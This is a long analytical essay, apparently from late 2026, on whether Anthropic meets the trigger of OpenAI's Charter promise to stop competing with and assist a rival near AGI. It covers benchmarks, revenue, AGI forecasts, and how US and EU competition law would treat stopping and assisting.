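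Then in November Anthropic did slow down. Amodei announced that it had postponed pre-training its next flagship model from November to January at the earliest. Pre-training is the long and expensive first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. UA.News reports that he attributed the delay to stricter safety and alignment requirements and said no incident had caused it. Anthropic had moved dozens of engineers from capabilities work to security, safety, monitoring and compliance, and was moving more than 100 other employees. It would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. Amodei acknowledged that smaller research runs would continue and make up some of the lost time.

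The delay is better evidence than the policy, because Anthropic gave something up when its shareholders had just bought in. But it affected only one model, for about six weeks, and the account of it comes from Anthropic. Outside assessors could confirm some of Anthropic's claims, namely that the run had not started, that the engineers had changed jobs and that the new requirements were in force. OpenAI and Anthropic have at times tested each other's models before release, as Fortune notes, so OpenAI has some first-hand basis for judging its rival.

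Anthropic therefore counts as safety-conscious if the term means taking risk seriously and sometimes making sacrifices to do so. Outsiders cannot yet tell whether Anthropic's or OpenAI's precautions would be adequate for AGI.

### Whether Anthropic is ahead of OpenAI

The leading models were very close in autumn 2026. On 27 October Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, published a new version of its Intelligence Index. The index combines nine tests and gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and general ability. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 57 and GPT-6.1 Sol 55, and Google's best model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored 50. A one-point lead could disappear with a different choice of tests or weights, and Artificial Analysis had just changed both.

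All three companies then released new models within ten days. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a roundup on a technical blog, dates Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 to 9 November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon to 10 November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 17 November and Google's Gemini 4 Neon to 18 November. By Anthropic's own figures, Fable 5.2 beat Opus 5.5 by 69.9% to 62.3% on FrontierSWE v2, a software engineering test, but trailed Gemini 4 Carbon by 51.4% to 53.9% on AutomationBench. A laboratory that led in October could have fallen behind by mid-November and regained the lead a week later.

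Ranking models by user preference gives a different order. On Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one, Google led the overall ranking for 23 to 29 November. IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese technology site's weekly report on the ranking, gives Gemini 4 Carbon 1527 points and Anthropic's best model, Opus 5.5, 1507. No OpenAI model was in the top ten, where the lowest score was 1501. Under Arena's Elo rating system, a gap of 20 points means that voters would prefer the higher-rated model about 53% of the time. The ranking puts Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, one place above Fable 5.2, so it is a poor guide to which laboratory is making the most progress.

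Anthropic's lead over OpenAI is clearer in front-end coding, which means building the parts of websites and apps that users see. Fable 5.2 scored 1822 and OpenAI's highest-rated model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 1764. By the same formula, voters would choose Anthropic's model about 58% of the time. That is a real advantage in one commercially important skill, but only weak evidence of how the models compare at most other paid work.

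All these scores describe models that customers can already use, whereas the condition concerns what a laboratory is about to build. Its unreleased models, computing power and speed of research matter more, but outsiders know little about them. They do know from Amodei that Anthropic would not begin pre-training its next flagship before January, which makes it a little less likely to reach AGI first.

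A rival that slows down for safety shows that it is safety-conscious, but it may stop meeting OpenAI's condition because it is now further from building AGI. Suppose a project has a 52% chance of building AGI within two years, spread evenly over the period, and stops all work for the first six weeks. Its chance falls to just under 50%, and it no longer meets OpenAI's example. Anthropic did not stop all work, and nobody has established that its chance was near 50%, but the calculation shows that a strict threshold could penalise the conduct OpenAI wanted to reward. If OpenAI ever applies the example, it would do better to estimate how soon the rival could succeed without the delay.

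### Why revenue is not the test

Anthropic's clearest lead in 2026 was in sales. Its revenue rose from $11.56 billion in the second quarter to $16.96 billion in the third, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026), based on the company's filing with the US securities regulator. OpenAI's revenue rose by roughly half over the same period, to $10 billion, according to Jin's *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion*.

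The comparison overstates the gap, because the two companies count revenue differently. Anthropic includes the full value of sales made through its cloud partners, while OpenAI leaves out the share that intermediaries keep, as Minval Politika explains. The two companies also grew at about the same rate from one quarter to the next, roughly 47% for Anthropic and 50% for OpenAI.

Even an exact comparison of revenue would not show who was closer to AGI. Sales depend on price, marketing and which customers a company pursues, and OpenAI had cut its prices to win business customers. In 2025 OpenAI's revenue was $13 billion, almost three times Anthropic's, but that did not mean OpenAI was three times as close to AGI. The reversal within a year reflects the sudden demand for AI agents that write code, where Anthropic did best, more than either company's research.

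Revenue matters indirectly, because it helps to pay for computing power. Anthropic's filing lists about $895.4 billion in commitments to buy or lease, almost all of it for computing and infrastructure. This is a better indicator of what Anthropic may be able to train than its quarterly sales, although a commitment is not a working data centre. The company had little profit to spend on these purchases. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reported that it had returned to an operating loss, which the filing puts at $567 million. OpenAI's operating loss was $10.9 billion. Both companies depend on investors as well as customers, and investors have so far been willing to fund both.

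### How close anyone is to AGI

Anthropic could lead OpenAI and still be a long way from AGI, because the Charter's definition of AGI covers most paid work. Anthropic reported in its filing that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its code in September 2026, but coding is only one kind of work, and the figure does not show how much people directed or corrected it. Anthropic's headcount also grew by about 170% in the year to September, to around 5,300. A company with a system that did most jobs better than people would have less reason to hire so many.

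Sales also suggest that paying customers mostly use AI agents for programming. Minval Politika reports that at both companies a few large customers account for a disproportionate share of business spending, and that the heaviest users at those customers are almost always software engineers. Both companies are trying to extend the agents to other office work. Until they succeed, the evidence that AI outperforms people at most economically valuable work is much thinner than the evidence that it writes code well.

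OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra as the beginning of the "AGI era" when it released the model on 3 September, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026). If OpenAI had claimed to have built AGI, the promise would have lost its purpose, because no rival could then come close to AGI before OpenAI did. Announcing an era is a weaker claim, and OpenAI did not publish the result that would have come closest to testing it. The newsletter Tech Trenches points out that neither the announcement nor the accompanying safety document included Astra's score on GDPval, OpenAI's own test of valuable tasks in 44 occupations. Tech Trenches adds that even a high score would not have proved that Astra was AGI, because GDPval covers single tasks, not whole jobs held over months.

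Anthropic's chance of building AGI by December 2028 can be no higher than the chance that any developer does. Forecasts for the whole field can therefore show that Anthropic doesn't meet the two-year example, but they can't show that it does.

Under the slower forecasts, no project meets the Charter's two-year example. In July 2026 the forecasting site Metaculus put the first general AI system at October 2032 and "weakly general AI", a lower bar, at August 2028. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports a median date of 2050 among experts and 2047 among forecasters with strong track records, assuming AGI arrives before 2100. Its definition is stricter than the Charter's, requiring a system to beat the top tenth of professionals in every occupation that is mainly not physical. The Charter requires a system to outperform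 humans only at most economically valuable work, so its threshold should be reached earlier, but it would have to be reached about two decades earlier to fall within the two years.

The forecasts of fast progress come largely from the AI companies. Altman's predictions had shortened to about two years by early 2026. In May Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a roughly 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system would build its own successor without human involvement, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* (2026). His forecast covers only AI research, though such a system might soon learn to do other kinds of work.

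Suppose that Clark's 60% applied to AGI as the Charter defines it, and to any developer. Anthropic would then have the better-than-even chance in OpenAI's example only if it succeeded in more than five out of six cases where any developer did. This is possible, because several laboratories could succeed within the same two years, but it is a lot to expect of a company with a one-point lead on one index and no lead on another. Showing that Anthropic meets the example therefore requires both a forecast that some developer will probably succeed soon and a reason to think Anthropic would very likely be among those that do.

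### The argument that OpenAI should already have stopped

An essay from early 2026 argues that OpenAI has met its own condition. daily.dev's *Based on its own charter, OpenAI should surrender the race*, a summary of the essay that shares its title, sets out the argument:

1. OpenAI promised to stop competing under a stated condition, and it gave a two-year example.
2. Altman's predictions now put AGI about two years away.
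3. OpenAI's flagship models rank below those of Anthropic and Google.
4. OpenAI has therefore technically met the condition and should stop competing.

The essay also uses the contradiction to illustrate a wider gap between OpenAI's founding principles and its commercial incentives, and between its marketing and its behaviour.

Its best point is that OpenAI cannot consistently tell investors and the public that AGI is about two years away and treat a promise about the last two years before AGI as a matter for the distant future. If Altman believes his forecast, OpenAI ought to have some view of which rivals might reach AGI first and whether it would help any of them. This holds even if the forecast is wrong, because the promise depends on OpenAI's own judgement.

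The conclusion still does not follow from the premises. Altman's forecast gives a date for AGI, but the example requires a particular rival to have a better-than-even chance of building it by then. A leaderboard of current models does not show that either rival has that chance. The summary also gives no argument that either rival is value-aligned and safety-conscious, which would be necessary even if the rival had a large lead. By November, one index supported the essay's case against OpenAI less than before, and another supported it more. Artificial Analysis had GPT-6 Astra one point behind Anthropic and seven ahead of Google, while Arena had Google first and OpenAI outside the top ten. If OpenAI stopped competing with whichever company led the rankings each week, it would have to change partners several times a year.

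A defender of the essay could reply that OpenAI should not benefit from its own vague wording, and that critics have to use public measures because OpenAI named none. That is a fair reason to ask OpenAI for a better measure, but it does not make a leaderboard a good one.

OpenAI's later statements come closest to an answer, though none mentions the essay. In April, Altman (2026) wrote in *Our principles* that he expected periods when OpenAI would need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. Under this approach, the laboratories would solve the problems together and then continue, without any of them having to withdraw in favour of the leader. Altman gave no condition for when such a period would begin either.

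By September OpenAI's leaders were also describing something like the late-stage race that the Charter had warned about. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as writing that racing ahead "at all costs seems absurd" once one takes the stakes seriously. In 2018 OpenAI had promised a step that it could take alone, but Axios found that AI executives and researchers increasingly believed they could not safely slow the race alone and wanted governments, rivals and outside institutions to impose restraint on everyone.

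On 30 November, a few hours after Amodei's essay, Altman and Brockman published a statement that goes further, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They propose limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and they write that competition "helps prevent a concentration of power". This gives OpenAI a principled reason to keep competing, because helping Anthropic win might create the concentration of power that OpenAI promised in the Charter to avoid. But the Charter also contains the promise to stop competing, and in 2018 OpenAI judged a late race dangerous enough to justify backing a rival. To reject Amodei's essay on this ground, OpenAI would have to explain why it now fears a single leader more than a race.

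### Which terms Anthropic meets

A rival must satisfy every part of the condition, and on the public evidence of early December 2026, Anthropic does not.

| Part of the condition | Anthropic's position | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Value-aligned | Met on the natural reading, doubtful on the strictest | OpenAI stating which values a rival must share |
| Safety-conscious | Met as an attitude; undecidable as a judgement that its precautions are adequate | An outside assessment of Anthropic's safeguards against a published standard |
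| Close to building AGI | Undecidable while OpenAI has set no measure of closeness | An agreed test of AGI and independent forecasts for each laboratory |
| Before OpenAI does | Not shown; the public lead is small and changes with the test | A confidential comparison of both companies' unreleased systems |
| Better-than-even chance within two years, OpenAI's example | Unmet on the slower forecasts; unproven on the fast ones | A forecast for Anthropic in particular |

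Anthropic most plausibly meets the parts of the trigger that describe its character. The unproven parts depend on progress inside both companies, and OpenAI can see only its own. It could learn more by asking Anthropic for a comparison through a third party that both trusted, and it could do so while still competing.

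## What stopping and assisting would mean, and whether competition law allows it

If OpenAI accepted that a rival had met the condition, it would have to both stop competing with that rival and assist it, because the promise joins the two with "and". OpenAI could stop competing on its own by giving up part of its work, but it could assist only if someone accepted what it handed over. OpenAI did not define either term.

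### How far OpenAI would have to stop

On the narrowest reading, OpenAI would stop training frontier models aimed at AGI but keep selling its existing models. This fits the worry OpenAI expressed in the Charter, because a race to AGI depends on what the laboratories train next. But the rival would still have to compete with OpenAI for customers, and a company losing sales may feel pressure to release its next model early.

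On a wider reading, OpenAI would withdraw the products that compete with the rival's, including ChatGPT. That would take commercial pressure off the rival, but it would also cut off the income OpenAI needs to pay for any assistance. On the widest reading, OpenAI would wind up the business. Its researchers could then join the leading project, but OpenAI itself could no longer assist anyone.

The fullest legal analysis of the clause is *AI & Antitrust* (2021), by Hua and Belfield, a competition lawyer and a researcher at Cambridge. They accept that the clause could lead a company to shut down or fundamentally change its business, but they also list milder ways to carry it out, such as slowing work on advanced AI, moving researchers to safety or applied projects, and putting staff on leave.

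OpenAI's promise to stop competing applied to only one project. OpenAI could stop competing with that project alone in products by leaving the markets where it was strongest. It could not do the same in frontier training, because any model good enough to compete with Google's would also compete with Anthropic's.

OpenAI also set no end date for stopping. A rival with a 55% chance of building AGI within two years has a 45% chance of failing to do so in that time. The Charter does not cover whether OpenAI could then start training again, and a laboratory that had lost its researchers and its place at the frontier would struggle to compete again.

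### What OpenAI could hand over

"Assist" could cover at least six kinds of help.

| Help | What the leader would gain | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | More researchers, including some who know OpenAI's methods | Employees choose their own employer and might prefer Google |
| Computing power | Larger training runs, or more testing | Suppliers may have to agree to a new user |
| Research | Methods that the leader has not found itself | Trade secrets, some of which Microsoft may use |
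| Model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model | A second strong model to study or use | The risk of theft, and the leader may already have a better model |
| Money | Whatever the leader needs most | OpenAI was making large operating losses in late 2026 |
| Safety work | More people to test and monitor its models | The leader would have to show unreleased models to a competitor |

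Some of this help could work against the purpose of the promise, which was to leave time for safety precautions. Extra computing power and researchers could bring AGI sooner unless the leading project used them for precautions. Help with safety work fits the purpose best, but the Charter already commits OpenAI to promoting the use of its safety research across the AI community. If "assist" adds anything to that commitment, it has to mean help for one project in particular.

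### How the clause differs from similar arrangements

A merger would both end the competition and transfer everything in the table. The clause does not require one, because OpenAI could stop competing and assist the other project while keeping its own board and name.

A pause is temporary, and danger is the usual reason for it. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) discusses a scheme for coordinated pausing in which a laboratory stops work on a model that fails tests for dangerous capabilities, and the other laboratories stop work on similar models until they meet certain safety thresholds. OpenAI's promise instead depends on a rival's success, and the rival continues its work.

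A licence lets someone else use a technology while its owner keeps competing. Microsoft has held one for OpenAI's models while OpenAI has continued to grow. Companies can also share safety research and keep competing. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models, and neither gave up any business.

### The need for a willing partner

OpenAI left the specifics to "case-by-case agreements", so the leading project would have to negotiate and could refuse. It might not want a competitor's staff in its laboratory, or might fear a lawsuit. If it refused, OpenAI could still keep its promise to stop competing, which doesn't require anyone else's consent.

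Negotiation could also improve the result. OpenAI could ask the leader to spend the extra time on safety, admit outside assessors, or share the benefits of AGI widely. But OpenAI has already committed to stop and assist without requiring such terms, so a rival that believed the promise would have little reason to agree to them.

### Investors, Microsoft and computing contracts

On safety and security questions, the PBC's directors may consider only the mission. A decision to stop frontier training because a race had become dangerous fits that rule fairly well. Giving a competitor computing power worth billions of dollars fits it less easily, and shareholders could argue that this was a gift of company assets rather than a safety measure.

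Microsoft has more specific rights than other investors. Its October 2025 agreement with OpenAI gave it rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including models built after AGI (OpenAI, 2025). Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when a panel of experts verified AGI or at the end of 2030, whichever came first. The agreement also kept Microsoft's intellectual property rights exclusive until AGI. That exclusivity would have made it hard for OpenAI to give its models to a rival in the situation the clause describes, when the rival is close to AGI but nobody has built it.

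In April 2026 Microsoft (2026) announced an amendment that removed much of this obstacle. Microsoft's licence still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI may serve its products on any company's cloud. Microsoft also kept its stake in OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI’s technology*, so it has a reason to resist a decision that would lower OpenAI's value. It also receives a share of OpenAI's revenue through 2030, up to a cap, and would presumably receive less if OpenAI withdrew its products. Separately, it reportedly obtained a veto over OpenAI's mergers in 2019.

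The licence limits what OpenAI can achieve by stopping. If OpenAI withdrew its products, Microsoft, a large shareholder, would still hold rights to the models, and the rival might have to compete with the same models under another name. The October agreement also allows Microsoft to pursue AGI alone or with others, and to use OpenAI's technology for this within limits on computing power.

OpenAI has also committed to buying computing power for years ahead. In October 2025 it contracted to buy a further $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud business. Directions on Microsoft (2026), an analyst firm's site, reports that OpenAI also agreed to use Google's cloud and planned to buy 2 gigawatts of capacity on Trainium, Amazon's AI chip. OpenAI would presumably still owe money under signed contracts if it stopped training.

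Passing the capacity to the leader could relieve OpenAI of the cost, but the suppliers would probably have a say. Amazon might not mind, because it holds a stake in Anthropic and planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI. Microsoft would lose more if the help reduced the value of OpenAI's shares.

Governments could object as well. *AI Pacing Agreements*, the law firm Holland & Knight's guide to coordinated slowdowns, lists export controls, trade secrets and directors' duties among the legal problems beyond competition law. Export controls would matter most if the leading project were foreign. The Charter does not limit the promise to American projects, but the US government seems very unlikely to let OpenAI send its best model's weights to a laboratory in China. Even a transfer between two American companies would raise security questions, because both would then have to protect the weights.

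### Competition law in outline

Competition law, which Americans call antitrust law, protects rivalry between companies because rivalry tends to lower prices and improve products. This is a problem for OpenAI because it made its promise in order to reduce rivalry.

The most relevant American laws are section 1 of the Sherman Act, which prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies "in restraint of trade", and section 7 of the Clayton Act, which prohibits mergers and acquisitions that harm competition. A company that decides by itself to leave a market normally breaks neither, because it has made no agreement and acquired nothing. If two rivals agree that one of them will leave, they may break section 1, even though customers have the same choice as if it had left on its own.

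Courts judge agreements between rivals in two ways, and the choice between them often decides the case. They usually treat agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output as illegal *per se*, without examining their effects or the reasons for them. They assess most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

Safety is not a reliable defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because a defendant cannot justify an agreement by claiming that competition itself is harmful. OpenAI justifies its promise with a similar claim, that a competitive race would leave too little time for precautions.

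The Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission could not settle the matter by promising not to enforce antitrust law against OpenAI. Felstead notes that state attorneys general can also sue, and that businesses and individuals bring most American antitrust cases. Private plaintiffs who win can usually recover three times their losses. California and Delaware could therefore supervise OpenAI's commitment to the Charter as charity regulators while also having the power to challenge OpenAI under antitrust law for honoring it.

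If OpenAI sold its business to the leader, or merged with it, the authorities would review the deal under merger law. They sometimes allow a company to buy a rival that would otherwise collapse, but this failing-firm defence is narrow. The company being bought must face a grave probability of failure, have little prospect of recovering through bankruptcy, and have looked for a buyer that would harm competition less. OpenAI has growing revenue and investors still willing to fund it, so it would not qualify merely because a rival was ahead.

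Merger review also takes time. Mondaq's *Antitrust Agency Insights* describes a struggling Ohio hospital that announced a sale to a local competitor in November 2025. FTC staff pressed the hospital to look for other buyers, it abandoned the sale, and another hospital system announced a purchase in September 2026. Ten months is over 40% of the two-year period in OpenAI's example, and a merger of two leading AI companies would be much harder to assess than a hospital sale.

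### The clause under European law

Hua and Belfield examine the clause under Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the European counterpart of section 1. Article 101 can apply to American companies whose agreements affect trade in the EU, and fines can reach 10% of a company's worldwide turnover. Hua and Belfield consider separately whether the promise is itself an unlawful agreement and whether carrying it out would involve one.

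A promise that OpenAI makes alone falls outside Article 101. Hua and Belfield worry that several laboratories might adopt the same promise after some contact or understanding between them. That could be an unlawful agreement not to compete, even if no laboratory ever carried it out. Public statements can be enough to break the rules. In a 2016 shipping case, the European Commission took the preliminary view that carriers had done so by announcing future price rises, because their rivals could learn from the announcements what they would do. Hua and Belfield therefore advise OpenAI not to persuade competitors to copy the clause.

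The promise's vague wording helps OpenAI under competition law, because competitors learn little about its future conduct from a sentence that specifies no measure, date or partner. A more exact promise would be easier to hold OpenAI to, but it would also look more like coordination if rivals published matching ones.

Hua and Belfield distinguish between carrying out the promise alone and doing so in collaboration. Article 101 would not apply if OpenAI decided entirely on its own to slow its research or move its staff to safety work. If it discussed the timing or method with the leader, the same steps could become part of an agreement. Joint research with the leader would be an agreement between competitors from the start.

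They think joint research would be most likely to break the law if both companies could have built advanced AI independently, they were already close to launching it, and no other company was a viable competitor. The second condition would almost certainly be met, because the clause applies only when a project comes close to AGI. In a partnership between OpenAI and Anthropic, it would also be hard to deny that each company could have succeeded independently. The case would then depend largely on whether any other company was a viable competitor.

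Google is the obvious remaining competitor, and its models are close enough to OpenAI's and Anthropic's that a regulator would probably count it as viable. That would help OpenAI's legal case but weaken its reason for stopping, because Anthropic would still have to race Google. Hua and Belfield call this a catch-22, because cooperation that leaves more competition in place is more likely to be lawful but does less to slow the race. As a compromise, they propose cooperating widely enough to dampen the race while leaving some competitors in it.

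EU law offers two exemptions, and neither fits the clause well. The first automatically covers joint research that meets set conditions. If the partners already compete, their combined share of the existing market must not exceed 25%. They also may not limit output or sales, which an agreement obliging OpenAI to withdraw its products would seem to do.

Otherwise the companies must prove that their agreement meets four conditions:

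1. It produces real gains, such as safer products.
2. Consumers receive a fair share of those gains.
3. It restricts competition no more than necessary.
4. It does not eliminate competition in a substantial part of the market.

Hua and Belfield think the main difficulty would be proving the gains. OpenAI would need evidence that less racing makes AI safer, whereas competition authorities generally assume that rivalry improves products, including their safety. The companies would find it easier to prove ordinary savings from combining their skills and equipment. The third condition has become harder to meet since 2021, because a regulator could now point to OpenAI's embedded assessors and ask why closer outside scrutiny would not achieve the same safety without removing a competitor.

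Hua and Belfield advise acting alone where possible and otherwise cooperating early, because cooperation removes less competition while a company is itself still far from building advanced AI. They also prefer shifting a laboratory's work towards safety rather than closing the laboratory. Their advice on timing conflicts with the clause, which OpenAI wrote for the late stage of development. Their advice on safety work is much easier to follow, since the Charter leaves the form of assistance open.

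Their analysis concerns European law and leaves out merger control and the rules on dominant companies, so it does not cover the fullest ways of carrying out the promise. The Commission has since replaced the research exemption they discussed. They also expected high costs and the incumbents' advantages to keep new competitors out. Anthropic, founded in the year their article appeared, now has higher revenue than OpenAI, so a regulator might expect more new competition than they did. But few newcomers could match Anthropic's spending commitments, which is a reason to expect less new competition.

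### The clause under American law

Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, reaches a similar view of the two halves of the promise. A commitment only to stop competing could count as OpenAI's own decision, which section 1 would not prohibit because there would be no agreement. But the rival would have to accept any assistance, and a court might see that arrangement as an agreement to restrict output. Felstead concludes only that the clause could raise antitrust issues, because the result would depend on facts that do not yet exist.

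He also assesses four forms of coordinated pausing that can be compared with the clause. A laboratory that pauses voluntarily, without any understanding with others, runs little antitrust risk. Laboratories that contract with one another to pause run a considerable risk, because a court could treat the contract as a restriction on output and condemn it *per se*. Laboratories that let a shared auditor trigger pauses would have a somewhat better argument for the rule of reason. If legislation required the pause, complying would not break antitrust law.

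The clause falls between the voluntary pause and the contract. Only OpenAI would stop, and the leader might produce more with its help, so total output would not necessarily fall. But unlike a pause, OpenAI's exit would leave one fewer leading competitor, perhaps permanently.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, an American statute, gives partial protection. It requires courts to judge joint research ventures under the rule of reason, and it lets partners who notify the authorities limit damages to actual losses. It excludes agreements that restrict the sale of products or divide markets. OpenAI could probably use it for joint safety research with the leader, but not for a promise to the leader to withdraw its products. Felstead proposes extending the Act to safety pauses that are transparent, time-limited and open to review. Even then, the Charter's clause would need an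 end date to qualify.

Companies also lost their main official guidance on collaborating with competitors in December 2024, when the Department of Justice and the FTC withdrew guidelines issued in 2000. AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*, a commentator's newsletter critical of the laboratories' cooperation, notes that the agencies asked for views on a replacement in February 2026 but had not issued one by July. Felstead thinks most safety cooperation, such as testing one another's models or sharing incident reports, would be lawful anyway, but he worries that laboratories will avoid it because they cannot be sure.

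### The 2026 dispute over an exemption

The uncertainty became a public dispute on 12 September 2026, when Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that laboratories in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits to development, possibly including limits on the computing power used for training. He acknowledged that some of this would need government mediation or antitrust waivers. "Pacing" here means that the laboratories all continue development but slow down together, whereas under the Charter OpenAI would stop competing.

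OpenAI's Altman wrote that pacing did not mean stopping and that the company did not need to wait for an exemption before giving the public more confidence in its safety, according to The Free Press Journal. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, said that it had already been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver to talk about it. These statements are compatible with Amodei's, since talking about safety carries much less legal risk than agreeing on limits. By 7 October, AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, according to *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026).

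FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for both new regulation and an antitrust exemption, because the two together would protect them from challengers. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* also quotes Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, who objected to a few companies writing the rules "behind an antitrust waiver".

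Other officials thought existing law gave the laboratories enough room to collaborate on safety. Stanley Woodward, who was then running the Department of Justice's antitrust division, invited them to bring him specific concerns. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, said that legitimate safety collaboration needed no exemption because the law did not prohibit it. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* cites a 2014 policy statement in which the agencies accepted the sharing of technical information about cyberattacks, but adds that this precedent does not settle whether rivals may coordinate their pace, output or release dates, the question that matters most for OpenAI's promise.

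Specialists also disagreed about how courts would treat a slowdown. Clubic's French report *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir mais le droit de la concurrence* gives several of their views. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thought the laboratories had hurt their case by talking about slowing down, because competition economists look first at whether an agreement reduces output. He thought the laboratories should have emphasised joint safety protocols and treated any delay as a consequence of those protocols.

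David Lawrence, a former policy director of the antitrust division, argued that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output in the end and that the doctrine of ancillary restraints protects them. Under that doctrine, courts apply the rule of reason to a restriction that is a necessary part of a legitimate joint project. This is probably OpenAI's best legal argument for a negotiated version of the promise. OpenAI would have to show that it and the leader had a real joint safety project, and that the project required OpenAI to stop its own training. That requirement would be difficult to show, since OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025 while both kept training.

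The dispute had not ended by mid-November. The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) mentions a new lawsuit over alleged coordination among leading AI developers to slow down. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked contributors on 17 November whether such coordination needs special protection. Even the narrow waiver Amodei requested, for "certain kinds of safety conversations", would not clearly have covered one laboratory's agreement to stop competing.

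### An example: OpenAI ends a training programme

Suppose OpenAI accepts that Anthropic has met the condition. It ends the training programme for its next flagship model and gives Anthropic the computing power it had reserved, some of it on Amazon's chips. The table shows how American law would probably treat each of these steps and others the companies might want to take.

| Step | Legal position | Reason |
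|---|---|---|
| OpenAI decides by itself to end the programme | Lawful alone | There is no agreement with a rival |
| OpenAI moves the researchers to safety work | Lawful alone | OpenAI may choose its own research |
| The companies test each other's models and share safety methods | Probably lawful | Courts would probably apply the rule of reason |
| Anthropic takes over the computing power and OpenAI promises nothing more | Uncertain | It adds to Anthropic's output, but a court could link it to the end of the programme |
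| Anthropic buys a business unit, with its staff and model weights | Needs merger clearance | It combines parts of two competitors |
| OpenAI promises Anthropic that it will not restart training | Risky, possibly illegal *per se* | Rivals would be agreeing to restrict output |
| The companies exchange prices, release dates or training plans | Risky | Each could adjust its plans to the other's |

OpenAI is legally safest if it documents its own reasons and ends the programme before it discusses anything with Anthropic. But it would then give up its position before it knew whether Anthropic would accept help or use the extra time for safety. If it negotiated first, it could get assurances on both points, but a plaintiff would have evidence that it ended the programme as part of a bargain.

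Payment raises a similar problem. If OpenAI gave the capacity away, the arrangement would look less like Anthropic paying a competitor to leave, but OpenAI's directors would have to justify the gift to shareholders. If Anthropic paid the market price, shareholders would have less reason to object, but it would look more like Anthropic was paying OpenAI to stop competing. The safest form would probably be a separate contract for computing power at the ordinary price, with no promise about OpenAI's future training, though Anthropic would then have no guarantee that OpenAI wouldn't start competing again.

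OpenAI could reduce the uncertainty by using the Department of Justice's business review procedure, in which companies describe a plan and ask how the antitrust division would respond. It could do this before a rival is close to AGI, but it would have to propose a specific plan, including which work it would stop and what it would hand over. A favourable answer would not prevent a state or a private company from suing.

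## Whether the clause limits the argument for staying at the frontier

Competition law allows OpenAI to decide on its own to stop competing, so it could keep at least that half of its promise. It is less clear whether the promise restrains OpenAI before the clause is triggered, when its directors decide how much money to raise and how fast to train. The argument for staying at the frontier justifies whatever keeps OpenAI level with the best laboratories. The stop-and-assist clause is the only place in the Charter where OpenAI promises to stop competing, and the two passages can be read together in three ways.

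### Three readings

On the means reading, a place at the frontier matters only as a way to make AGI go well, and the clause marks the point at which OpenAI should give up that place. The best support for this is the order of the Charter's sentences. OpenAI states its mission, adds that helping others to achieve it would also count, and then writes "To that end, we commit to the following principles". Technical leadership is one of those principles, so OpenAI committed to leading for the sake of an outcome that somebody else might bring about. The cutting-edge sentence also begins with a purpose, being effective at addressing AGI's impact on society, and then states what OpenAI needs to achieve it.

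The means reading implies more than OpenAI promised. If being at the frontier is a means, OpenAI should give it up whenever it stops serving its purpose, and a rival's success is only one way that could happen. OpenAI's own lead could do harm, or the race could become dangerous years before anyone was close to AGI. OpenAI named only a rival's success and did not specify whether this was an example or the sole case.

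On the last-stage reading, the clause is a narrow exception that does not restrict earlier racing. OpenAI introduced the promise with "Therefore" after stating a worry about "late-stage" development, and gave a two-year horizon as an example of when it might apply. In the passage on technical leadership, it wrote that AI would have broad effects before AGI and that it would strive to lead in some areas. A laboratory could honour both passages by racing until the last two years before AGI and then checking who was ahead. OpenAI's later *Planning for AGI and beyond* also fits this reading, since it describes the company as becoming more cautious as its systems get closer to AGI.

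But nobody has fixed when the last stage begins. Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* (2026), drawing on an Axios report, reports that Greg Brockman called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" at the launch of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and said he personally thought "we're there". If he is right, the last stage has already ended, and OpenAI never announced its start.

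There may also be no last stage, in which case an exception for it would never apply. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, written while all three were affiliated with OpenAI, point out that AI development may be a perpetual race in which companies try to stay ahead indefinitely.

On one reading, OpenAI itself decides whether it has to stop competing, so the clause does not limit the argument for staying at the frontier. The hedged wording of the trigger and OpenAI's failure to name a judge support this reading.

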